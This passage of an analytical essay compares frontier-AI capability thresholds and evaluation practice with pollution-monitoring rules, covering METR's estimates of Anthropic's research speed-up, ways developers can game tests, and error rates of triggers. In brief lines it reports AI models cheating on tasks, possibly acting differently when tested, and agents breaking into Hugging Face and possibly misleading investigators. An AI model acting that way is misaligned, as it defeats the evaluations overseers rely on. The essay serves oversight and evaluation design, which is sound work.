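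They also matter for judging whether the faster pace will last. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's line through eight of its models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, while Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, was 5.8 points above it. A single jump of 5.8 points would raise one year's gain from 13.6 to 19.4, a ratio of 1.4, even if the underlying pace never changed, and the ratio would return to 1 the following year.

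METR considers a lasting change more plausible because the unreleased models kept improving after the jump. A mixture of the two also fits. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph for different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. That would be a real acceleration, but it would leave Anthropic well short of double speed.

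Brinsa reports that METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If an analyst instead dated old models by public release and new ones by internal availability, two months before release, a 16-point gain that took twelve months would appear to take ten, and the pace would look 20% faster than it was.

### A scale without a natural unit

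All these comparisons assume that one point on the index represents the same difference in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Ozone has a physical unit, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 parts per million adds as much ozone as a rise from 0.07 to 0.08, whereas the difference in capability between two AI models has to be inferred from the tasks they solve.

Suppose a model solves 50% of a benchmark, its successor a year later solves 70%, and the next model a year after that solves 90%. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the two gains in ability are equal and progress is steady. If task difficulty follows a bell curve, with most tasks of middling difficulty and few very hard, the second gain is about 1.4 times the first, so the same scores show acceleration.

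METR tried several assumptions of this kind. According to Brinsa, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across them, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may differ for messier work.

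METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company whose models made the first gain in one year and the second in the next would appear to have kept a constant pace when it had sped up.

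Even with a physical unit, two statistics drawn from the same readings can move in opposite directions. Cutting exhaust fumes usually lowers a city's worst ozone peaks, but it can raise ozone on ordinary days, because fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. Over ten years, the peak on a city's fourth-highest day might fall from 0.090 to 0.080 parts per million while its average daily peak rises from 0.040 to 0.043. An official would report improvement or decline depending on which figure they tracked.

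Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November survey of public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the newest models are the hardest to measure, estimates of the new pace of progress will be less certain than estimates of the old one.

The published ratios, side by side, show how much rests on these choices.

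| Estimate | Ratio | Main choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| Haiku system card, as reported by Mowshowitz | About 1.7 | Fewer unreleased models |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | Anthropic's models only, with a break in October 2025 |
| METR, with all developers | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | The shape of the scale |
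| dprkay | 1.63 | A separate jump at Mythos |

None of the central estimates reaches 2, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to base its determination on expectations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, reads the public report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Most of METR's relevant researchers leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it in July, but the two views are compatible because Cotra was judging the situation in the autumn.

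### How much of the speed-up must come from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. That figure would easily meet the policy's third condition, which requires only that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration.

Comparing the current pace with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI is a much stricter test. METR's ratio of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If 20% of that increase has causes other than AI, progress without AI would now run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old pace. The actual pace is then 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times what Anthropic would expect without AI. For that figure to reach 2 with AI's share still at 80%, the actual pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

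The policy requires a doubling against both baselines, so on this reading even a clear doubling of the historical pace would not be enough. Anthropic may intend something looser, such as a projection of the old trend. The two baselines would then usually be close together, so the stricter one would add little to the requirement.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. Brinsa reports that employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. One researcher described trying many more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Neither answer shows how fast the company would have moved without AI.

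### What would settle the disagreement

The next six months should usually show whether Anthropic's index is still rising by 30 points a year, or whether Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace has returned to 15 a year. The index should gain about 15 points in the first case and seven or eight in the second, a gap large enough to stand out in most cases from the typical error of 2 points in each score.

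Under the assumptions in the window table, it would take more than two years to tell a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.0, even if everyone agreed on the baseline. A threshold at exactly 2 therefore requires more precision than the data can give while the answer is still useful.

Anthropic could make its forecasts checkable without revealing how it trains its models. It could state now what index score it expects its best internal model to reach by a given date, and let METR confirm the result. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. A single predicted score would reveal much less than training data or methods.

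The cause is harder to establish. Anthropic could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen research projects and compare how quickly those projects and the others produce useful results. This would slow the projects without the model, and it would measure researchers' output rather than the company's overall progress, but it would be better evidence than a staff poll.

Anthropic could set the baseline without an experiment by writing into the policy how many index points a year count as the old pace, which models and dates that number comes from, and whether other companies' models are included.

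## Whether written rules invite gaming

If Anthropic's policy defined double speed as 30 index points a year, outsiders could check whether the company had crossed the threshold, but the company would also know that 29 points would keep it below. Critics of precise rules expect companies to aim for 29. Supporters reply that under a vague rule, a company could reach 35 and still deny having crossed the threshold.

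AI policies are too new to have produced much evidence on whether written rules invite gaming, but air-pollution limits have produced a good deal. This is because economists can sometimes check official readings against satellite images or pollution forecasts, or look for suspicious patterns in the readings themselves.

### Cleaner air on measured days

Measuring fine particles in the air has traditionally meant collecting a filter by hand and analysing it in a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule of measurement days before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days.

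The study covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. A NASA satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and estimated the particles in the air from how much sunlight they blocked. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so a difference between measured and unmeasured days probably comes from people who know the monitoring schedule. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmeasured days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when that average had been well below the limit.

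Zou found no such gap around sites that measure every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the same calendar but measure other pollutants with no legal limit. When a one-in-six-day site closed, the gap there disappeared. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a measured day. That suggests local governments contributed to the gap, though the calendar influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

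The air was cleaner on measured days, so the official average could be too low even if every reading was correct. Suppose a county averages 16.0 micrograms per cubic metre on unmeasured days and 7% less on measured ones. Its official average is 14.9, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time, but the air its residents breathe averages 15.8. Gaps that large seem to have followed single bad months, so few counties would have benefited this much over a whole year.

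The weak point was the published sampling schedule. In AI, the equivalent is the choice of which version of a model to test, and when. A developer could test an early version and then release one with further training. The developer would have more control than any city, because it sets the schedule itself.

### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

EPA normally requires readings on at least 75% of the scheduled days in each quarter and ignores the missing days. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether state and local agencies use this allowance to skip days with high pollution. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so its public alerts show when it expected high pollution.

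Mu and colleagues first looked at a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. It recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013, when lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge caused huge traffic jams. An EPA investigation blamed an equipment malfunction. The researchers examined 21 pollution alerts over seven years. The monitor normally delivered readings on 88% of days, but the rate fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by almost 29 points on the day of the alert and the day before. When they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the runs produced a difference as large as the real one.

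They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 monitors (12%) had a suspicious pattern, compared with the 68 (5%) expected by chance alone. More than half of the suspicious cases therefore probably have a cause other than chance, although the test cannot identify which ones. Many of the suspicious monitors were close together, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix, and they were more common in counties already violating a federal limit.

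EPA staff suggested an innocent explanation, that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues answer that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record. The data cannot establish anyone's motive. But readings from nearby monitors suggest that very high pollution at the suspicious sites was more common on the missing days than on the recorded ones, so the official averages were too low whatever the reason.

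An AI tester who discards crashed or faulty runs assumes, as the EPA does, that the missing results resemble the recorded ones. That assumption is wrong if, for example, a model tends to crash the test server when its attack is about to succeed.

### Readings just below the cut-off

China's central government used to grade city officials partly on "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was no higher than 100. The cities reported their own readings. A city earned the full 20 points for air quality if 85% of the year's days were blue, and below that level each extra blue day was worth about a tenth of a point.

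In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) used confidential daily data from 113 cities to look for signs of false reporting between 2001 and 2010. Pollution varies smoothly with the weather, so a city should have about as many days slightly above the cut-off as slightly below it. A sudden drop in the number of days just above the cut-off suggests that somebody changed the numbers, because a city that closes factories to save its record will have more days below the cut-off but can't control the air precisely enough to create a sudden drop at exactly that point.

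About half of the cities had a suspicious break at the cut-off in their readings for PM10, the particles that usually decided whether a day counted as a blue-sky day. Ghanem and Zhang found no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the result. The signs of manipulation were strongest on calm, clear days, when a false report would have been hardest to notice. In Chengdu, an extreme case, 52 days in 2007 fell just under the cut-off and none fell just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimate that officials manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

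This is the best evidence of outright falsification in any of these studies, but it is indirect, because for most cities the researchers had no independent measurements to compare with the reports.

Chinese cities could exploit the cut-off because they produced the readings themselves. AI developers also produce their own scores, and their testers could keep a score low without changing any numbers if they stopped improving the prompts and tools when a model came close to the cut-off. Unlike cleaning a city's air, getting a low score from a capable model takes no work. The test used on the Chinese readings would not detect this, because it needs thousands of readings and developers publish only a handful of scores for each threshold.

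### Days struck from the record

Under the US Exceptional Events Rule, a state can ask EPA to exclude high air pollution readings caused by an exceptional event, often a wildfire. The exclusion can keep an area from being classed as violating the limit (Jacobson, 2025).

Suppose a site's five highest daily ozone readings in a year are 0.080, 0.078, 0.075, 0.073 and 0.069 parts per million. The fourth-highest is 0.073, above the limit of 0.070. If EPA excludes any one of the first four days, the fourth-highest becomes 0.069, which is below the limit.

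LexBlog reports that EPA let Arizona exclude six Phoenix-area readings above the limit, all from 20 June 2015, because of a wildfire in California. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Bahr v. Regan* (Ninth Circuit, 2021). The court said the evidence showed that smoke had reached the monitors and that the readings were abnormal for similar conditions. It also deferred to EPA on the technical findings.

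An investigation by MuckRock, the California Newsroom and the Guardian found that exclusions under the Clean Air Act had removed pollution from the records of more than 70 counties, home to over 21 million people. KQED's *Wildfire Smoke Increasingly Getting Clean Air Act Exemption, Investigation Finds* reports a total of 166 days for California's counties since 2016. The journalists call the rule a loophole. The rule can be defended on the grounds that Arizona could not have put out a fire in California or stopped the smoke by setting stricter limits on Phoenix's factories. But people in Phoenix still breathed the smoke, so whether an exclusion is fair depends on whether the verdict is meant to describe what a state did or what its residents inhaled.

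States apply to exclude an air-quality reading after they have seen it, and someone then has to decide whether the event was exceptional. EPA's *Guideline on Data Handling Conventions for the 8-Hour Ozone NAAQS* (1998) called for "a case-by-case decision based on reasonable judgment". AI developers are in the same position when they interpret an ambiguous phrase in a threshold after seeing the test results.

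### What AI developers can choose

Each of these weak points has a counterpart in an AI test. The table adds one more, retiring tasks, which resembles closing a monitor. The last column gives examples where a choice affected or could affect a result, but none is proof of manipulation.

| Choice | Equivalent in air regulation | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which version to test, and when | Calendar of measured days | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July |
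| How hard to try | Cities reporting their own readings | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques |
| Which runs to discard | Missing readings | Discarding runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, instead of counting them as failures, raised its time horizon from 11 hours to 71 |
| Which tasks to retire | Closing a monitor | OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High biological capability |
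| How to read a phrase | Deciding what is "exceptional" | OpenAI had to decide whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems |

AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

A change looks more like manipulation if the people who made it had already seen the result and it moved the verdict in their favour. Retiring the two biology tests looks much more like honest maintenance, because OpenAI published its reason and still treated Astra as having reached the High level. Otherwise the change would look suspicious, since OpenAI had already seen Astra's scores and dropping the tests would weaken the case for High. OpenAI's reading of "many" went against its commercial interest, and METR, which had no model to sell, published the results for each way of counting Sol's cheating.

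Honest revision and gaming can both begin with a decision to build new tests. METR's example protocol advises that when a model crosses an early, crude threshold, the developer should often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions that may prove unnecessary. METR also warns there that the developer would then face intense pressure to build tests that produce the result it wants.

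### The dispute over Anthropic's autonomy threshold

In 2024, a critic who compared developers' testing practices accused Anthropic of reinterpreting a threshold in its first policy, a 50% success rate on autonomy tasks. The policy had made the threshold binding, but the critic said Anthropic had begun to treat it as a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for a closer look. The critic accepted that no Anthropic model had crossed the threshold and that it might have been too low, but argued that Anthropic should have raised it through a formal change of policy.

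The critic later noticed that another passage in the policy described the threshold as part of a safety buffer. On 15 October 2024 the critic withdrew the charge, concluding that the policy was ambiguous but had not really made the commitment. Anthropic published a new policy that day. In the change log, it explained that it had replaced the old policy's placeholder tasks with ones it considered a stronger test. It conceded that someone could read the old policy as requiring a formal amendment first.

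This is weak evidence of gaming, since no verdict changed and the accuser retracted the accusation. But it shows how an imprecise rule can make an honest company look dishonest. One more sentence stating whether a score of 50% required new safeguards or only further tests would have prevented the dispute. The 2026 disagreement over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed was also partly about how to read the policy after the data had come in.

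### Bending an unwritten judgement

Precise rules invited gaming in two of the four air-pollution cases. Local officials could cut pollution on the days it was measured only because EPA published the monitoring schedule, and Chinese cities knew to report 99 because the cut-off was 100. In the other two cases, gaming was possible because the rules let states decide when to switch off a monitor and which events to call exceptional. Every choice in the table of AI examples is also discretionary, so at present vague rules give AI developers more room for gaming than precise ones do.

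Replacing the rules with judgement would not have removed the motive to game the result either. A state that wanted a favourable verdict could have stressed its good months, explained away the bad ones and called the result a balanced assessment. It would have broken no rule, and economists would have had no rule to test its behaviour against. Zou's study depended on the official calendar, Mu and colleagues needed to know when each monitor was supposed to be running, and Ghanem and Zhang needed an exact cut-off. A developer that decides by judgement can likewise test a convenient version of its model, put little effort into the tests and set awkward runs aside without breaking any promise an outsider could point to.

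Critics of written rules can fairly object that no rule is complete. The EPA has been revising its instructions for five decades, and states still find loopholes in them. Somebody has to be able to respond to tricks that a rule's writers did not foresee.

US air regulation gives much of that discretion to the regulator. Mu and colleagues point out that if a particle monitor has too few readings, federal rules let EPA consider how diligently the state ran it and what nearby monitors recorded. A state can ask for an exclusion, but EPA decides. In AI, the developer usually writes the rule, runs the test, interprets the result and grants any exceptions.

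### Closing the gaps in advance

The easiest remedy is for the developer to register its settings before the test, as medical researchers register a clinical trial. It would record the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget, how it will treat crashed runs and when it will stop testing.

Without a fixed stopping point, a developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off in one round of tests. If the developer can run up to five independent rounds and keep the lowest score, the chance that the model passes rises to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. METR's protocol allows repeated rounds but requires a statistical correction for them. A developer that still can't show with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold must keep testing or treat the model as above it.

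EPA's Acid Rain Program, which caps emissions from power plants, treats missing data more strictly than the ozone standard does. When a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor delivers less than 90% of its hourly readings, EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A plant that switches off its monitor can only make its record worse. Mu and colleagues report near-perfect compliance with the programme. AI testers could similarly count every unexplained missing run as a success. That would be too harsh if the test software often fails for ordinary reasons, so the developer should be allowed to repeat a crashed run under the same settings.

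Retired tasks need a different safeguard. Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of four levels of difficulty, and a model solves 100%, 80%, 40% and 0% of them, for an overall score of 55%. If the developer retires eight of the easiest tasks because every model solves them, the score falls to 44%, which could take the model below a 50% threshold. METR avoids this by averaging within each level and then adding the averages. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.2 before and after the change. This method doesn't help if the developer drops a whole level or fills one with unusually hard tasks. As a precaution, EPA requires a state to notify it before shutting down a monitor that has recorded ozone above the limit.

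Registration can't guarantee effort, because a developer can promise 50 million tokens per attempt and still write a poor prompt. Another team therefore has to try to beat the score.

### Surprise tests and raw records

More frequent testing gives less opportunity to prepare. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although some response remained at sites far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day would have removed the opportunity, but it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. Choosing the days at random would also have solved the problem, but the EPA considered the administrative costs too high.

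Random testing should be easier for AI because nobody has to travel to collect a physical sample. Outside evaluators could keep a large pool of secret tasks and draw from it only after the developer has committed to a version of the model. They could also retest the released version on a date they choose. Critics can't check tasks they haven't seen, but evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing each set of tasks after using it.

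Outsiders need the records of all runs, including those the developer threw away, to catch selective discarding. If a developer wrongly discarded 20 of 400 runs, an evaluator who read a random tenth of all 400 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, but would find none if given only the 380 remaining runs. The law doesn't yet guarantee such records. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they have to keep.

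Reading the records is also expensive. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR had to examine about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which took roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for access, money and tools is only partly independent.

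When a developer changes a rule, it should publish the reason, the date, and the verdict on current models under both the old and new versions. If the two verdicts agree, the change is probably harmless. If they differ, the old rule should apply until an independent reviewer has checked the new one. Anthropic's public log already gives dates and reasons, and adding the two verdicts would take little extra work.

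### Verification under California's law

California has begun to set up outside checks on AI developers, but most are voluntary or years away. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and that the registry starts in 2029. State agencies had until 16 November to recommend whether to make audits mandatory and whether evaluators should work inside the companies.

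ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely for the kinds of gaming described here, because a developer that stops improving its prompts a week early is harder to catch than one that fails to publish a framework.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, are more favourable. They describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. This should produce evidence for better rules later without locking in bad ones now. But they also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers has since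 joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that few people can do this work.

The Carnegie report also lists how detailed developers' frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early. Because the state can penalise a large developer for departing from its own framework, a company that promises five attempts per task at 50 million tokens takes a legal risk that a company promising "holistic judgment" avoids. Unless California requires a minimum level of detail from every large developer, SB 53 will reward vaguer frameworks.

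## Which errors to accept and where to set the trigger

Even if a developer registers every task, attempt and token in advance, the score may be too close to the cut-off to show whether the model has crossed the threshold. The rule then has to specify whether to treat such a score as a crossing. Doing so will produce more false triggers, in which the developer declares a crossing that has not happened, but not doing so will cause the developer to miss more real crossings.

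### The starting assumption

A hypothesis test keeps its starting assumption whenever the data are inconclusive. Barnett and O'Hagan's formulation for environmental standards assumes that a site complies, whereas Guttorp assumes that it violates the limit. Thompson and colleagues agree with Guttorp's reading of the Clean Air Act, in which wrongly declaring compliance is the worse error.

McBride and Ellis (2001), in *Confidence of Compliance*, call these approaches "benefit of doubt" and "fail-safe". Their example is a sewage plant whose nitrogen discharge must stay below a limit for at least 98% of a three-month summer. An inspector checks this with about 350 samples. An inspector who presumes compliance, and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach, must pass the plant if up to 12 samples are over the limit. One who presumes a breach, and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly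 clearing the plant, can pass it only if no more than 2 are over. If 3 to 12 samples are over the limit, the two inspectors reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

The gap is just as wide for AI. Suppose the threshold is a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs a model once on each of 100 independent tasks. With the same 5% limits, a tester who presumes the model is below the threshold will declare a crossing only if it solves 59 or more. A tester who presumes it is above the threshold will clear it only if it solves 41 or fewer. For any score from 42 to 58, the verdict depends on what the tester presumed. METR's example protocol presumes a crossing.

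McBride and Ellis would rather calculate the probability of compliance directly, using Bayes' theorem. The inspector states a belief about the plant before sampling, called a prior, and updates it with the data. This gives a court the number it wants, but the result can depend on the prior, as it did on the presumption before. Suppose the limit allows 5% of samples to be over, every sample so far is clean, and the inspector wants 95% confidence that the plant complies. With a prior meant to favor no particular view, the inspector needs 38 samples. With an optimistic prior, under which about 1% of samples are expected to be over, 2 are enough. The ordinary test that presumes a breach requires 59. A developer confident that its model was harmless could likewise clear it after very little testing, although that confidence would be on record.

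### Polluted rivers and the 10% rule

American states have argued about this choice for decades, because section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act requires them to list waters that fail quality standards and then plan how to clean them up. EPA's guidelines told states to list a water when more than 10% of its samples exceeded the limit for a pollutant. Smith, Ye and colleagues (2001) calculated how often this rule misclassifies waters in *Statistical Assessment of Violations of Water Quality Standards under Section 303(d)*. The samples are few. Virginia, for example, sampled each station once a quarter and assessed its waters every two years, so an assessment might rest on eight samples.

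A river whose true rate of bad samples is exactly 10% is just acceptable. With ten samples, the state wrongly lists it if two or more are bad, which happens 26% of the time. With nine samples, a single bad one makes 11% and is enough for a listing, so the chance of a false listing rises to 61%.

Smith and colleagues propose a binomial test, which uses the same count of bad samples but lists a river only if that count would be improbable at a true rate of 10%. If the state accepts at most a 10% chance of a false listing, at least three bad samples out of ten are needed, while 16 out of 105 are enough. EPA's *Binomial Statistical Test* explains that the share needed for a listing approaches 10% as samples accumulate, because a larger set gives more certainty that it represents the whole water body.

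Reducing false listings means missing more rivers that should be listed. Saiz (2004), in *Evaluation of the Environmental Caucus's Binomial Method Critique*, a memo written for California's water board, calculates how likely the binomial test is to list a river from ten samples at every true rate. The table compares some of these figures with the same calculation for the 10% rule.

| True share of bad samples | Chance of listing under the 10% rule (two or more bad) | Chance of listing under the binomial test (three or more bad) |
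|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 26% | 7% |
| 15% | 46% | 18% |
| 25% | 76% | 47% |
| 40% | 95% | 83% |

If a quarter of all samples from a river would be bad, the river is clearly polluted, but the binomial test misses it more than half the time. California's environmental groups raised this objection when the state proposed a statistical rule. *Comments on Draft Water Quality Control Policy* (2004), by the Environmental Caucus of the AB 982 Public Advisory Group, argued for keeping the 10% rule, partly because its two error rates were balanced.

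Saiz had already criticised an earlier version of the groups' calculation, which added up the errors over every possible true rate and so did not produce a probability. The claim that the two errors balance still holds for ten samples if "polluted" means a true rate of 25%, since the 10% rule then misses 24% of polluted rivers and falsely lists 26% of borderline ones. It fails for nine samples, where the rule misses 7.5% of polluted rivers and falsely lists 61% of borderline ones. Saiz's conclusion that only more samples can reduce both errors at once is harder to dispute. Smith and colleagues consider neither method adequate with fewer than 20 samples.

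The groups also noticed that the draft rule could discourage sampling. It required at least three bad samples to list any river with 20 or fewer samples, so a polluter with two bad samples out of six would have had good reason not to pay for a seventh. The rule also treated listing and delisting almost alike, so a river could move on and off the list repeatedly. Five bad samples out of 30 would put it on, one more clean sample would take it off, and one more bad sample would put it back. The groups wanted delisting to require stronger evidence and fresh data. An AI policy needs the same protection. Once a model has crossed a threshold, reversing the verdict should require a score well below the cut-off on new tasks.

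### A cut-off at 50 of 100 tasks

Now suppose an AI policy ignores presumptions and simply declares a crossing when a model solves 50 or more of 100 independent tasks. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it solves exactly k tasks is

P(k) = C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

Adding this up from k = 50 to 100 gives the chance of a trigger. A model with a true rate of 45% triggers falsely about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% goes undetected about 13% of the time. The second figure is lower because a score of exactly 50 counts as a crossing.

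A test's operating characteristic curve shows the chance of a trigger at each true success rate. For a perfect test, that chance would jump from zero to 100% at a true rate of 50%. Here it rises gradually, from about 3% at a true rate of 40% to 54% at 50% and 98% at 60%. Lowering the cut-off shifts the curve to the left, so the test misses fewer models above the threshold but triggers on more models below it. Adding tasks makes the curve steeper and so closer to the perfect test's.

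| Rule | False trigger at a true rate of 45% | Missed trigger at a true rate of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more of 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 45 or more of 100 | 54% | 2% |
| 56 or more of 100 | 2% | 54% |
| 200 or more of 400 | 2.5% | 2% |

Lowering the cut-off takes no extra work, but here it triples the false triggers. Quadrupling the number of tasks greatly reduces both kinds of error, if the developer can write or buy 300 more good tasks.

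Testing several versions of a model raises the chance of a false trigger. If a developer tests ten versions, each with a true rate of 45%, and any one of them can trigger, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%, assuming the errors are independent. If every version faces the same 100 tasks, a set that happens to suit one will probably suit the others, so the real figure would lie between 18%, the chance for a single version, and 86%.

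Water regulators also face this problem. *Use of Binomial Statistics for Assessment* (Bell, 2024) gives an example in which a 20% chance of exceeding a target in any one year becomes a 67% chance of exceeding it at least once in a five-year assessment. Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, used to list waters for toxic substances after two bad samples, however many good ones there were. If each sample from a river has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of listing the river is 0.4% with ten samples and 60% with 200. Oregon DEQ acknowledges that the policy discouraged people from submitting long-term data. AI developers have a similar reason to test less if every test is another chance of a costly false trigger.

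Raising the cut-off to 56 would reduce the chance of any false trigger among the ten versions to about one in six. But the test would then miss a version with a true rate of 55% more than half the time, which is a poor trade-off if the developer releases that version.

### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between the trigger and the level considered dangerous. It has to cover two things, the first of which is chance. If the dangerous level is a true success rate of 55% and the policy accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the trigger on 100 tasks can be no higher than 47 successes. On 400 tasks it can be 204, or 51%, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves this part of the buffer, from 8 percentage points to 4.

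The second is the model's improvement between one test and the next, from better elicitation or further training. A developer that expects this to add 10 points has to trigger at a true rate of 45%, which puts the cut-off at 37 of 100 tasks or 164 of 400. Only more frequent tests or better forecasts of improvement can reduce those 10 points, so adding tasks doesn't help.

METR proposed a very large buffer in 2024. It thought a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold. The leading models of late 2025 had horizons of around five hours on METR's later measure, so they all exceed this bound. A buffer that wide is useful as an early warning, but once every new model exceeds the bound, the developer needs another way to tell which ones are dangerous.

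### A cheap alert, then a fuller study

The National Academies' *Waterbody Assessment*, a 2001 review of the listing programme, suggests listing rivers in two stages. States would first put a river on a preliminary list after a quick look at whatever data they had. They would then have to monitor it more closely, but not yet plan a clean-up. After a fuller study, they would either move the river to the official list or clear it.

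States might be tempted to leave awkward rivers on the preliminary list indefinitely. The National Academies therefore recommend moving a river to the official list automatically if the state hasn't resolved the river's status by the end of the monitoring cycle, usually about five years. Uncertainty can then delay a listing but not prevent it, which also gives polluters a reason to help pay for the monitoring.

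The same design works for the AI trigger. Suppose that solving 45 or more tasks out of 100 raises an alert, and the developer then runs 400 fresh tasks with a cut-off of 200. A model with a true rate of 45% sets off the alert 54% of the time, but it passes both stages and causes a false trigger about 1.4% of the time. With ten such versions and independent errors, the chance of any false trigger is about 13%, down from 86% under the single test. The developer misses a model with a true rate of 55% about 4% of the time, compared with 13% under the single test. A model with a true rate of 35% rarely sets off the alert, so testing it takes about 110 tasks on average instead of the full 500.

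The tester can run even fewer tasks by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2017) compares this method with California's binomial test and reports that it needs fewer samples on average for similar error rates. To tell a true success rate of 45% from one of 55%, a tester could keep drawing tasks until the model has either 15 more successes than failures, and is judged to have crossed the threshold, or 15 more failures than successes, and is cleared. Each error rate would be just under 5%, and the test would take about 136 tasks on average at either true rate. A fixed-length test would need about twice as many. Some runs will take much longer than average, so the policy also needs a maximum number of tasks and a rule for classifying a model that reaches it.

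The safety of a two-stage rule depends on the protections in force between the stages. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it restricted work with the model before finding that it was Critical. A written rule could add the National Academies' deadline and treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the fuller study is not finished within, say, 30 days.

### What each mistake costs

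Smith and colleagues argue that error rates should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. When a state wrongly lists a river as polluted, it pays for a study, which state agencies expected to cost $50,000 to $200,000 in simple cases and up to $1 million in complex ones. Farms and factories may also have to install controls they don't need, and people may stop swimming in clean water. If the state misses a polluted river, swimmers may fall ill and fisheries may lose their stock.

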